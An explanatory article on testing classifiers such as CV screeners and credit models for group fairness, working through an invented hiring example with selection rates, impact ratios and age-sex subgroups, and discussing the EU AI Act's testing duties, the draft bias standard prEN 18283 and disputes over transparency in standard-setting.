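# Testing classifiers for group fairness by dividing their outputs across protected groups, and what non-discrimination law requires

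## What a group fairness test compares

A group fairness test checks software that sorts people. The tester groups everyone the software has judged by a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, divides the software's outputs into categories, and compares the proportion of each group in each category. Psychometricians were already asking similar questions about educational tests in the late 1960s. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) dates the move into machine learning and software engineering to about 2008, and finds that 89% of publications on fairness testing have appeared since 2019.

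Employers now use classifiers to screen job applications, and banks use them to decide on loans. In the European Union, both uses come under the 2024 AI Act, which requires examining data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. Whoever runs a test therefore has to decide what to compare, and the same classifier can do well under one comparison and badly under another.

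### From a score to a decision

Most such software is built around a classifier, a model that assigns each person to a category. The classifier usually reduces the recorded facts about a person to a single number, the score, and then compares the score with a fixed value, the cut-off. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2019) write this as f(x) = 1 if r(x) > t, and 0 otherwise, where x is the facts about the person, r(x) is the score, t is the cut-off and f(x) is the assigned category.

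Their simplest example involves no machine learning. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and a doctor might treat everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. Someone who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms scores 30.9 and is classified as at risk. The index runs too high for tall people, so the classifier's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others, although nobody intended that.

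A trained classifier learns from data how to compute a score, which typically estimates the probability of some outcome, such as that an applicant will repay a loan. The cut-off for acceptance is a separate choice that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting someone is as bad as wrongly rejecting someone, and the score is a true probability, the best cut-off is one half. If wrongly accepting someone is worse, the cut-off should be higher. An employer can therefore change who gets an interview by moving the cut-off, without changing the model.

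### Two partitions and a table of counts

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. Grazioso and colleagues distinguish the legal category from the dataset column that represents it. This matters because the column may be missing or may contain someone's guess. People who share one value of the attribute form a protected group, so men are a protected group in this sense, as are women.

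The test needs two partitions, which are divisions that put each item in exactly one class. The tester partitions the people by protected attribute and the outputs by category, then counts the people in each combination of group and category. The tester can also combine several protected attributes into one. For example, two sexes and three age bands make a single attribute with six values.

In an invented example, an employer uses a CV screener, a classifier that reads applications and selects people to interview. The screener classifies 1,200 men and 800 women. The employer also knows which of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, though real employers seldom know this about the people they turn away.

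| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 480 | 272 | 752 |
| – qualified | 420 | 224 | 644 |
| – not qualified | 60 | 48 | 108 |
| Not shortlisted | 720 | 528 | 1,248 |
| – qualified | 180 | 96 | 276 |
| – not qualified | 540 | 432 | 972 |
| All applicants | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 34% | 37.6% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable output, here a place on the shortlist. It is 40% for men (480 out of 1,200) and 34% for women (272 out of 800). A tester can compare the two rates by their difference, 6 percentage points, or by their ratio. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which gives 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85 for women and 1 for men.

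The same gap can give very different impact ratios. A gap of 6 points gives a ratio of 0.93 when the rates are 90% and 84%, but 0.40 when they are 10% and 4%. The ratio also depends on which output the tester looks at. The screener rejects 60% of the men and 66% of the women, and 60 / 66 is 0.91. The ratio of acceptance rates is 34 / 40, or 0.85, which shows a larger disparity. The definition specifies the favourable output for this reason.

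If the screener had shortlisted women at the men's rate, it would have chosen 320 women, 48 more than it did. If the employer can interview only 752 people, equal rates would mean about 451 men and 301 women, so roughly 29 places would go to women instead of men.

Such a table doesn't show whether a particular applicant was treated fairly. That is a question of individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar treatment. Applying this requirement takes a measure of who counts as similar to whom, and Grazioso and colleagues observe that people rarely agree on one in practice. Group tests dominate partly because they require only counting.

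### Disparity, bias and discrimination

The table shows the 6 points, but it is harder to decide what to call them, and the literature uses its terms loosely. The most useful vocabulary comes from *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper by staff of the ACPR, the authority that supervises French banks and insurers. The paper does not state the ACPR's official position. Chhun, Fliche and Uri separate three levels, using a scheme they credit to Loubes and colleagues.

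A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. Disparities are common and can arise without ill intent. For example, a lending model that uses income will score groups differently wherever their incomes differ. A bias is a disparity that departs from some standard, which anyone alleging bias has to name and defend. Often the standard is accuracy, in which case a model that makes more errors for one group is biased against it. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable in its context, given the harm, the rights at stake and the applicable law. Measurement alone can establish a disparity but not discrimination, which requires a judgement.

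Whether the screener is biased, and against whom, depends on the tester's standard. The screener shortlists 70% of the qualified men (420 of 600), 70% of the qualified women (224 of 320), and 10% of the unqualified in each group. A tester who requires equal error rates among the qualified and among the unqualified finds no bias. A tester who requires equal overall accuracy finds a slight bias against the men, because the screener is right about 80% of them and 82% of the women. A tester who requires men and women to be shortlisted at equal rates finds a bias of 6 percentage points against the women.

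Chhun and colleagues also describe how to investigate the source of a disparity by comparing the gap in the model's outputs with the gap in a reference variable. If the outputs differ more than the reference does, the model has amplified an existing disparity, and if they differ less, it has dampened one. Here, 50% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, so the screener has dampened a 10-point gap to 6 points. This comparison is only as reliable as the reference. If "qualified" rests on ratings by managers who used to mark women down, the 10-point gap may reflect their bias, and the comparison is then only weak evidence that the screener is fair.

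Other authors, such as Grazioso and colleagues, follow an older definition of bias as a systematic and *unfair* tendency to disadvantage some people in favour of others. Two testers could therefore agree on every count and still report opposite findings about bias in this screener. That is a good reason to report the disparity first and argue afterwards about whether it is bias.

The French scheme overlooks discrimination that occurs without a disparity between groups, because it assumes that discrimination always involves one. EU law prohibits direct discrimination (treating someone worse because of a protected attribute) as well as indirect discrimination (a neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage without justification), and a single person can suffer the direct kind. A screener could reject some women because they are women, favour others through a quirk in its training,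 and still end up with a rate of exactly 40% for both sexes. Comparing group rates alone can neither prove discrimination nor rule it out.

### Why deleting the attribute does not remove the disparity

The natural remedy is to remove sex from the data, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. Chen and colleagues' formal version requires that two people whose other recorded features are identical receive the same output. Any classifier that never receives the protected attribute and treats identical inputs identically meets this condition, whatever its selection rates are, so meeting the condition is no evidence about those rates.

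Suppose a screener has no information about applicants' sex and shortlists every qualified applicant and nobody else, selecting 600 men and 320 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the gap is 10 points and the impact ratio is 0.80. This disparity is larger than that of the less accurate screener in the table, because a larger share of the men are qualified. Chhun and colleagues make the same point about credit, where unequal education and employment give groups different risk profiles, which a model reflects whether or not it uses the protected attribute.

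Many ordinary facts about a person correlate slightly with sex, and together they can be enough to reconstruct it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States correlated weakly with being female. One visit barely helps in guessing a person's sex, but a whole browsing history helps a lot. In an idealised case, each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with the averages d standard deviations apart, and the n features are independent within each group. If the groups are the same size, the best possible guess is right with probability Φ(d√n / 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For d = 0.2, one feature gives 54%, 25 features give 69% and 100 features give 84%.

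If the deleted attribute was useful for prediction, a retrained classifier will infer it from a combination of the remaining features and compute essentially the same function as before. Chhun and colleagues name postcode, type of telephone and spending habits as possible stand-ins for ethnic origin, and consider leaving the attribute out largely obsolete for AI models. However, there may be no good stand-in if the classifier uses only a few features, chosen to be nearly independent of one another.

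CVs written by language models can reveal gender even after personal details are removed. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 names each and had language models write a CV for every pair, so the inputs for each profile differed only by name. They then removed personal details, neutralised gendered job titles and trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the name had been a man's or a woman's. It was right for 82.5% of the CVs from ChatGPT and 87.7% of those from Gemini, compared with 50% by chance. The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a specialist, which the models used more often in CVs with women's names. Guesses about whether a name was German or Turkish were close to chance. Because language models wrote these CVs,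 the percentages may not hold for CVs that people write, and the researchers warn that recoverable gender is not proof of discriminatory hiring.

Texts written by people give similar, though weaker, evidence. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers changed every name and pronoun in letters for a medical residency programme to a female one, yet models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy. Masking the words that most revealed gender only reduced accuracy to 60%. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) worked with 709,000 résumés from IT firms and could remove much of the gendered information by deleting individual words. Past a certain point, though, their screening model performed worse, presumably because some of the words that hint at gender also describe the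 work.

Hiding the name on a CV may achieve very little if the software hardly reacts to names. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter already in use, rescored 300 CVs with different names at the top. The average score moved by about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number. Masking affiliations, which the tool's own redaction leaves in place, had about twice that effect, even though the institutions were invented and carried no prestige. Both effects are small, but a name swap holds the rest of the CV fixed, so it cannot detect the disparities that enter there, which a group test is meant to find.

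Deleting the protected attribute also makes fairness harder to test, because the test needs the attribute even if the classifier doesn't. The job site Jobindex stopped asking new users for their age and gender in 2021. To measure fairness there, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) had to infer gender from first names, and this method gave no answer for 5.5% of the sample.

### What the tester has to decide

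de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, interviewed 22 people on AI projects at a South American software company and found that they mostly tested for fairness ad hoc. That is risky, because the table above can support quite different conclusions, depending on a handful of choices. They build on one another, so the order matters.

1. Which legal duty does the test serve? A developer preparing a recruitment system for the EU market and an employer answering a rejected applicant need different evidence.
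2. Which groups should the test compare, and where will the data on the protected attribute come from? Women as a whole may do well while women over 50 do badly.
3. How should the outputs be divided? "Shortlisted or not" is the coarsest partition of a score. Finer ones can show differences that it hides.
4. Who should be compared with whom? All men with all women gives 40% against 34%, and qualified men with qualified women gives 70% against 70%. The tester could also ask how many of the people on the shortlist are qualified, or compare only applicants with equal experience.
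5. How large a disparity is acceptable? This figure is the tolerance, and the tester has to fix it before seeing the results. A gap of 6 points passes if the tolerance is 10 points and fails if it is 5. Some rules in the United States prescribe the comparison and a benchmark for it.
6. What does the measured disparity mean in law? Much turns on whether the employer can justify the practice behind it.
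7. When should the test be repeated? The 2,000 applicants are one batch, and next year's may differ, as may the cut-off.

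## The duties in the EU AI Act that call for a test

The AI Act regulates software roughly as EU law regulates medical devices and toys, in that whoever puts a product on the market must first show that it meets certain requirements. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these belong to products that EU safety law already covers. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their intended use. The list includes filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness, so CV screeners and credit-scoring models are high-risk systems.

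Most of the duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the body that uses the system. If a software company sells the CV screener to the employer, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screener for its own use is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment kept both definitions.

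Together, the provider's duties amount to an obligation to test for discrimination. However, the Act contains no fairness metric and no threshold for judging whether the screener's gap of 6 percentage points is too large.

### What the provider has to do

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the life of the AI system. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Discrimination is one of these risks because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right under the EU's Charter. Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*, an analysis of the Act's rules on discrimination, that the first draft of this article did not mention fundamental rights. The Council, which represents the national governments, added them in 2022.

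Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before placing it on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the provider. A provider that has identified discrimination against women as a risk of the screener would therefore choose a comparison and a tolerance, and write both down before running the test.

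Article 10 covers the training data from which a model learns, the validation data developers use to tune it, and the testing data they keep apart for an independent check. Under Article 10(2)(f), the provider must examine all three for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law". Article 10(2)(g) requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the groups on whom the deployer will use the system. Article 4a allows providers and deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias.

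Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions for use, which include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. The screener's provider might report its overall accuracy for each sex, 80% for men and 82% for women. "When appropriate" gives the provider some discretion, but there seems to be little reason to leave out figures for men and women in recruitment. Meding concludes that the general transparency rule in Article 13(1) does not oblige anyone to use fairness metrics. That seems right, but the more specific rule about groups is difficult to follow without at least one figure per group.

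Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. For example, suppose the screener regularly retrained on the people it had shortlisted and the employer had hired. If it shortlisted few women, it would have few successful women to learn from and might shortlist even fewer next time. The rule does not cover a screener whose model stays fixed after release.

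Finally, Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that includes the metrics the provider used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", the signed and dated test reports, and the system's accuracy for specific groups. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. This requirement is modest but useful, because the choice of metric can determine the test result.

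Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public cannot see it. Equinet's *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide for national equality bodies, treats access to the documentation as one of those bodies' powers under the Act. People investigating a discrimination complaint may therefore read a provider's test reports.

### What the deployer has to do

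Article 26 requires the employer to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the screener, and monitor how it works. If the employer has reason to think the screener poses a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and suspend use. If the employer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Article 26 does not explicitly require an employer to compare selection rates, but an employer that never compares them will struggle to notice the kind of risk it is supposed to report. Meding points out that a provider may not know the setting in which a deployer will use its system, so the provider's test alone may be incomplete or unsuited to that setting. The 2,000 applicants on whom a provider tested its screener, for example, may differ a good deal from the people who apply to a particular hospital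 or bank.

Under Article 25, an employer that makes a substantial modification to the system becomes its provider. A substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the provider tested the screener only at the cut-off that shortlists 37.6% of applicants, and the employer raises the cut-off until 10% get through. The gap between men and women could be quite different at the new cut-off, and the provider has not measured it there. Whether that is a substantial modification probably depends on what the provider planned for, so it makes sense for providers to test a range of cut-offs and state the range in the instructions.

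Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The article covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI therefore needs an assessment, but a private employer that screens CVs with AI does not unless it provides public services. Meding reads the article as binding only public bodies, which is narrower than its text.

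An impact assessment need not involve any statistics. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that the European Commission offers to EU-funded AI researchers. The researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Keeping the ratings separate prevents a good rating for privacy from hiding a bad one for equality, but the method does not replace a comparison of outputs between groups.

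### Does Article 10 cover outputs?

The Act's most explicit duty to look for bias concerns data sets, while most fairness metrics describe outputs. If the 2,000 applicants in the CV example are the provider's testing data, the provider can count the men and women, compare the shares of each labelled "qualified", and find out who assigned the label before the screener runs. The shortlist, selection rates and error rates exist only after it has run, and the provider could change all of them by moving the cut-off, without altering the data.

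On Meding's strict reading of Article 10, the examination under 10(2)(f) covers only the data used to build and evaluate the system. The paragraph mentions outputs that "influence inputs for future operations", but Meding doesn't consider outputs its main focus. Article 10(2)(g) seems inspired by the literature on output metrics, but it refers back to the biases identified under (f), so those metrics do not apply directly. Article 15(4) regulates outputs, but only for systems that continue to learn. This leaves a gap for biases that come from the design of the algorithm rather than from the data, and Meding finds it unclear why the Act leaves it.

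Meding argues that general non-discrimination law, including the Charter and the EU's equality directives, may still govern the outputs of an ordinary high-risk system, because the AI Act does not directly regulate them. The Act could be a *lex specialis*, a specific law that prevails over general law, but only on the questions it covers. Meding leaves open the exact relationship between the Act and general non-discrimination law, and expects the EU's Court of Justice to clarify it.

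The Act's preamble supports that conclusion even without the *lex specialis* argument. It describes the Act as complementary to existing law on fundamental rights and employment, which suggests that both apply even where they overlap. An employer accused of discrimination therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that the screener's training data had passed an examination under Article 10.

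The Act itself can also be read as requiring an output test. Meding points out that the provider has to know which biases in the data are *likely* to lead to discrimination, which is very hard to predict for a large model by looking at the data. The obvious way to find out is to run the trained system and compare its outputs for different groups. The Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system", which is only possible by looking at what the system does.

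Other provisions also support a duty to test. The testing rules in Article 9 are binding in their own right and apply to the whole system, though Meding's discussion of that article does not address them. Annex IV requires providers to report the metrics used to measure discriminatory impacts, and a provider cannot report metrics that it never calculated. Annex IV is weaker support, however, because an annex about documentation arguably cannot create a duty that the articles lack.

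The preamble to the 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also suggests that the legislators were not thinking only about data sets. It gives an example of the biases that justify processing sensitive data: biases in tools that score applications for public permits or licences, which can prevent certain groups from accessing public services. The example describes a tool's effect on people, and the bias could come from the data or the design. The passage isn't binding, and it explains a permission to process data rather than a duty to test.

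On balance, a provider would find it hard to defend selling a CV screener without having compared its outputs for men and women, but Article 9 is a firmer basis for a duty to compare them than Article 10. This difference could affect the technical standards that will spell out Article 10. Meding warns that a standards committee must stay within the law, so it may not be able to require output tests if the Act demands only data tests.

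### When the duties start to apply

The duties for Annex III systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending Regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament adopted its position on the amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The amending Regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Published accounts give different adoption dates, presumably because they refer to different steps in this sequence.

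According to the preamble, the changes were needed because the standards meant to help providers comply were late, as were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing AI systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels has only given itself more time. That description is fairly accurate for fairness testing, where the timetable has changed far more than the duties. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas most criticism from equality advocates is that it demands too little.

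The requirements may change more for AI in regulated products. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where the law on those products already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. This power does not cover CV screeners or credit scoring, which are high-risk because of Annex III.

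Under Article 111, a system that is on the market before the duties apply generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers therefore have an incentive to release systems before December 2027, and employers who buy one early cannot assume that the provider has tested it to the Act's requirements.

### How a standard becomes a way to comply

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards organisations write these technical documents at the Commission's request to set out how a company can meet a law's general requirements. The Commission requested standards for AI in 2023 and replaced that request with an amended version in 2025. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, handle the work through a joint committee called JTC 21.

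Once a committee has finished a standard, the Commission assesses it and can then cite it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may choose another method, but they must then demonstrate that it satisfies the Act, so most will probably prefer the standard. The presumption applies only to the AI Act and does not protect providers from claims under the equality directives.

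The European Commission described how it supervises this process in a reply of 12 February 2026 to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as observers and do not take part in the drafting. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fit together. In the final review, the Commission will check, among other things, that a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible.

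The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard is inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. It also said that guidance could fill gaps caused by the delay.

Existing documents on bias do not have the same legal effect. *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks*, an international technical specification that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2024, covers much of the relevant material. But *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of Europe's standards bodies, emphasises that it is a technical specification and not a standard. The first standard that the Commission cited for the AI Act, on 14 October 2026, concerns quality management.

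### The draft standard on bias

The standard that matters most for group fairness tests, prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, is still a draft. Work on it began in November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN. The draft covers both bias in the data used to build or assess a system and "system or model bias" caused by choices in the algorithm's design, so it goes beyond a strict reading of Article 10.

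Oddly, DIN's description of the draft's subject includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by their own specifications for the system. Taken alone, this would mean that a gap a company didn't mind would not count as unwanted bias. DIN adds the words "in the context of the AI Act", which presumably rule out that reading, because a provider's specification can't make prohibited discrimination acceptable. It would still be worth stating this more clearly in the final text.

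*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes the procedure in the draft, which opened for public comment in October 2026. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the Charter. For each risk, it chooses and justifies a metric. It sets its tolerances before running any test. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

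The draft places the burden of proof on the provider, who has to show that a system is acceptable. An equivalence test places the burden in the same way. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's outputs, but only recommends testing its outcomes in the real world. The provider of the CV screener would therefore have to examine the applicants' data and compare the shortlists, but would not have to find out how many of the shortlisted men and women eventually got the job.

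A provider can cheat by choosing, among several metrics, one that makes its system look fair, which Meding calls "d-hacking" or "fairness hacking". Writing down the metric and the tolerance before seeing the results makes this difficult, if the provider is honest about when it wrote them down.

The draft would still allow two providers with identical screeners to reach opposite conclusions. One provider, worried mainly about women getting fewer interviews, could compare selection rates with a tolerance of 5 points and find that its screener fails. The other could worry more about overlooking qualified women, compare the shares of qualified men and women who are shortlisted, and find that its screener passes. Each could give a sensible justification for its choice, and Napolitano reports that the draft states that a system cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

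This freedom may cause trouble when the Commission applies its checklist, which is meant to exclude arbitrary choices. The drafters could reply that a choice with a documented justification isn't arbitrary, and that a single metric for every high-risk system would suit some uses badly. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the quality of the justification very important, and someone other than the provider must be able to judge it.

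A draft standard on AI risk management takes a similar approach. Its scope, published by BSI, the British standards body, requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable but does not specify acceptable levels. The standards are therefore unlikely to give providers a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

The bias standard, prEN 18283, may still change. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with an interest in a draft who comes from a country that belongs to CEN and CENELEC can comment during the public enquiry, even if they aren't a member of their national standards body. The committee then has to work through the comments, and the Commission has to assess the finished text. Until the Commission cites the standard, following it creates no presumption of conformity. The draft is still a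 sensible guide for a provider that needs to start testing now, because its main steps also help to satisfy Article 9 and Annex IV.

### Who checks the provider's work

For most Annex III systems, including those used in recruitment and credit, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own system and documentation, signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements, and adds the CE marking. Independent assessment bodies are mainly involved in biometrics and some regulated products.

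Napolitano objects that the company that profits from a system also judges whether it is fair. Rejected applicants have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, what biases it found or how large a gap it considered acceptable, because only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. Applicants are therefore unlikely to challenge a badly chosen threshold. Outsiders have uncovered important cases, but Napolitano points out that someone had to investigate first. For example, the organisation Global Witness investigated how Facebook delivered job advertisements, and equality authorities in the Netherlands and France later found the practice discriminatory.

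Cofone (2026) complains in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. Under the draft, a provider could influence the standard through the committee, choose the metric and the tolerance, and then assess the result.

Self-assessment has some safeguards. Market surveillance authorities can inspect the documentation and order corrections, and providers that break their obligations face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Napolitano also worries that providers can declare that a system on the list is not high-risk. Providers should not be able to do this for a CV screener, because Article 6 does not allow the exception for systems that profile people. But all these safeguards depend on authorities having enough staff and expertise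 to question a provider's reasoning, and the EU delayed the duties partly because national supervision was not ready. Meding considers it an open question whether self-assessment is enough to protect people's rights.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members of the committee that writes the standards represented companies or consultancies, and only 9% represented civil society (Euronews, 2025). In July 2025, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public.

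The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two counts may be compatible, because someone counted as an independent expert in one could be counted as a consultant in the other. This is hard to check because the Commission has no official statistics and the committee's online platform does not list experts' professional affiliations. The Commission also argued that writing technical standards requires industry expertise and that companies will be the standards' main users. That is a good reason to have companies on the committee, but it does not explain why their representatives' employers should be confidential.

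The legal dispute is over when a standard becomes law. The Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) and found an overriding public interest in access to them in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). The complainant concluded that the drafting should be open too. The Commission replied that a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission may be right about the law, but by the time the public can read a cited standard, the committee has already settled the fairness questions that outsiders would have wanted to influence.

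The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, as her office's news release of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), reported. The outcome therefore partly supports both sides, although the suggestions do not oblige CEN or CENELEC to open their meetings.

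Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs standard-setting. For prEN 18283, the public enquiry remains the main opportunity for people outside the committee to object to how the draft handles groups, metrics and tolerances.

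## Choosing the groups and obtaining the data

The AI Act requires providers to look for discrimination but does not list the groups to compare. Other EU law contains two lists of protected grounds, one much longer than the other.

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, quoted by Chhun and colleagues, contains a long list of protected grounds. It includes familiar ones such as sex, age and ethnic origin, as well as language, political opinions, genetic features, birth, property, social origin and membership of a national minority. The list is open-ended because the article prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" these.

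The EU's equality directives are narrower, and their lists of protected characteristics are closed. In employment, they cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, such as bank loans, they cover only sex and racial or ethnic origin. The directives therefore cover an age gap in a CV screener but not in a credit-scoring model. National law can go further. The French penal code, for example, lists 26 protected characteristics.

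Article 10 of the AI Act mentions both biases that lead to prohibited discrimination and biases that harm fundamental rights, so it is safer for a provider to start from the grounds in the Charter, as the draft standard on bias does. Testing all of them isn't realistic, though. Few employers could find out their applicants' political opinions, for example, and most applicants would not want them to try. A sensible minimum for the CV screener is to test the six employment grounds and give a written reason for each Charter ground left out.

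To test for discrimination on a protected ground such as ethnic origin, someone has to choose which groups to compare. New York City prescribes the categories for its audits of hiring software, but EU law leaves the choice to the tester. A broad category such as "migration background" can combine people the screener favours with people it rejects. "Disability" has the same problem, because a screener that penalises gaps in employment may harm people who have had long illnesses but not affect people who are deaf.

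### Cutting age into groups

Age is a number, so the tester has to choose where to divide it into groups. Chhun and colleagues mention ten-year brackets as an example. A single cut at 50 can hide differences among people over 50. In the CV example, the screener shortlists 52 of the 200 women over 50, or 26%. Those 52 could consist of 40 out of 100 women in their fifties and 12 out of 100 women aged 60 or over. Women in their fifties would then do as well as men, while the rate for the older women would be 12%.

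A tester who can move the boundary between age groups after seeing the results can also hide a disparity. The remedy, as with metrics and tolerances, is to fix the age brackets beforehand and write down the reason for them. Using more than two brackets also helps, because EU law protects young workers as well as older ones.

An auditor can also leave age as a number instead of dividing it into brackets. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that can measure the correlation between age and a numerical output, such as a score or the size of an error. This avoids arbitrary cutoffs, but it only detects a steady rise or fall. If a screener prefers people in their forties to both younger and older applicants, the correlation can be zero, even though brackets would reveal the pattern.

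With several groups, the tester also needs a way to summarise the gaps between them. Duong and Conrad, in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, discuss subtracting the lowest selection rate from the highest, which Žliobaitė recommended after talking to legal experts. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, also use the largest gap between any two groups, but keep track of its direction, so the result shows which group is ahead. Including the direction seems worthwhile in any report that lawyers will read.

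### Combining sex and age

So far, the CV example has compared only men with women. Here are the same 2,000 applicants grouped by sex and age, counting people who are exactly 50 as over 50.

| Shortlisted | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 360 of 900 (40%) | 220 of 600 (36.7%) | 580 of 1,500 (38.7%) |
| Over 50 | 120 of 300 (40%) | 52 of 200 (26%) | 172 of 500 (34.4%) |
| All ages | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 272 of 800 (34%) | 752 of 2,000 (37.6%) |

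Women over 50 have a selection rate of 26%, which is 0.65 of the men's rate, even though the impact ratios for all women (0.85) and all people over 50 (0.89) don't look alarming. Women under 50 are selected at 0.92 of the men's rate, and age makes no difference among the men.

If the screener had shortlisted women at the men's rate, it would have shortlisted 48 more, 28 of them over 50, although only a quarter of the women are over 50. An employer who knows this can look for causes that particularly affect older women, such as how the screener treats career breaks. The figure for all women would probably have led the employer to investigate the wrong causes first. The table does not show whether the older women were as well qualified as the others, so the gap justifies an investigation but does not yet establish bias.

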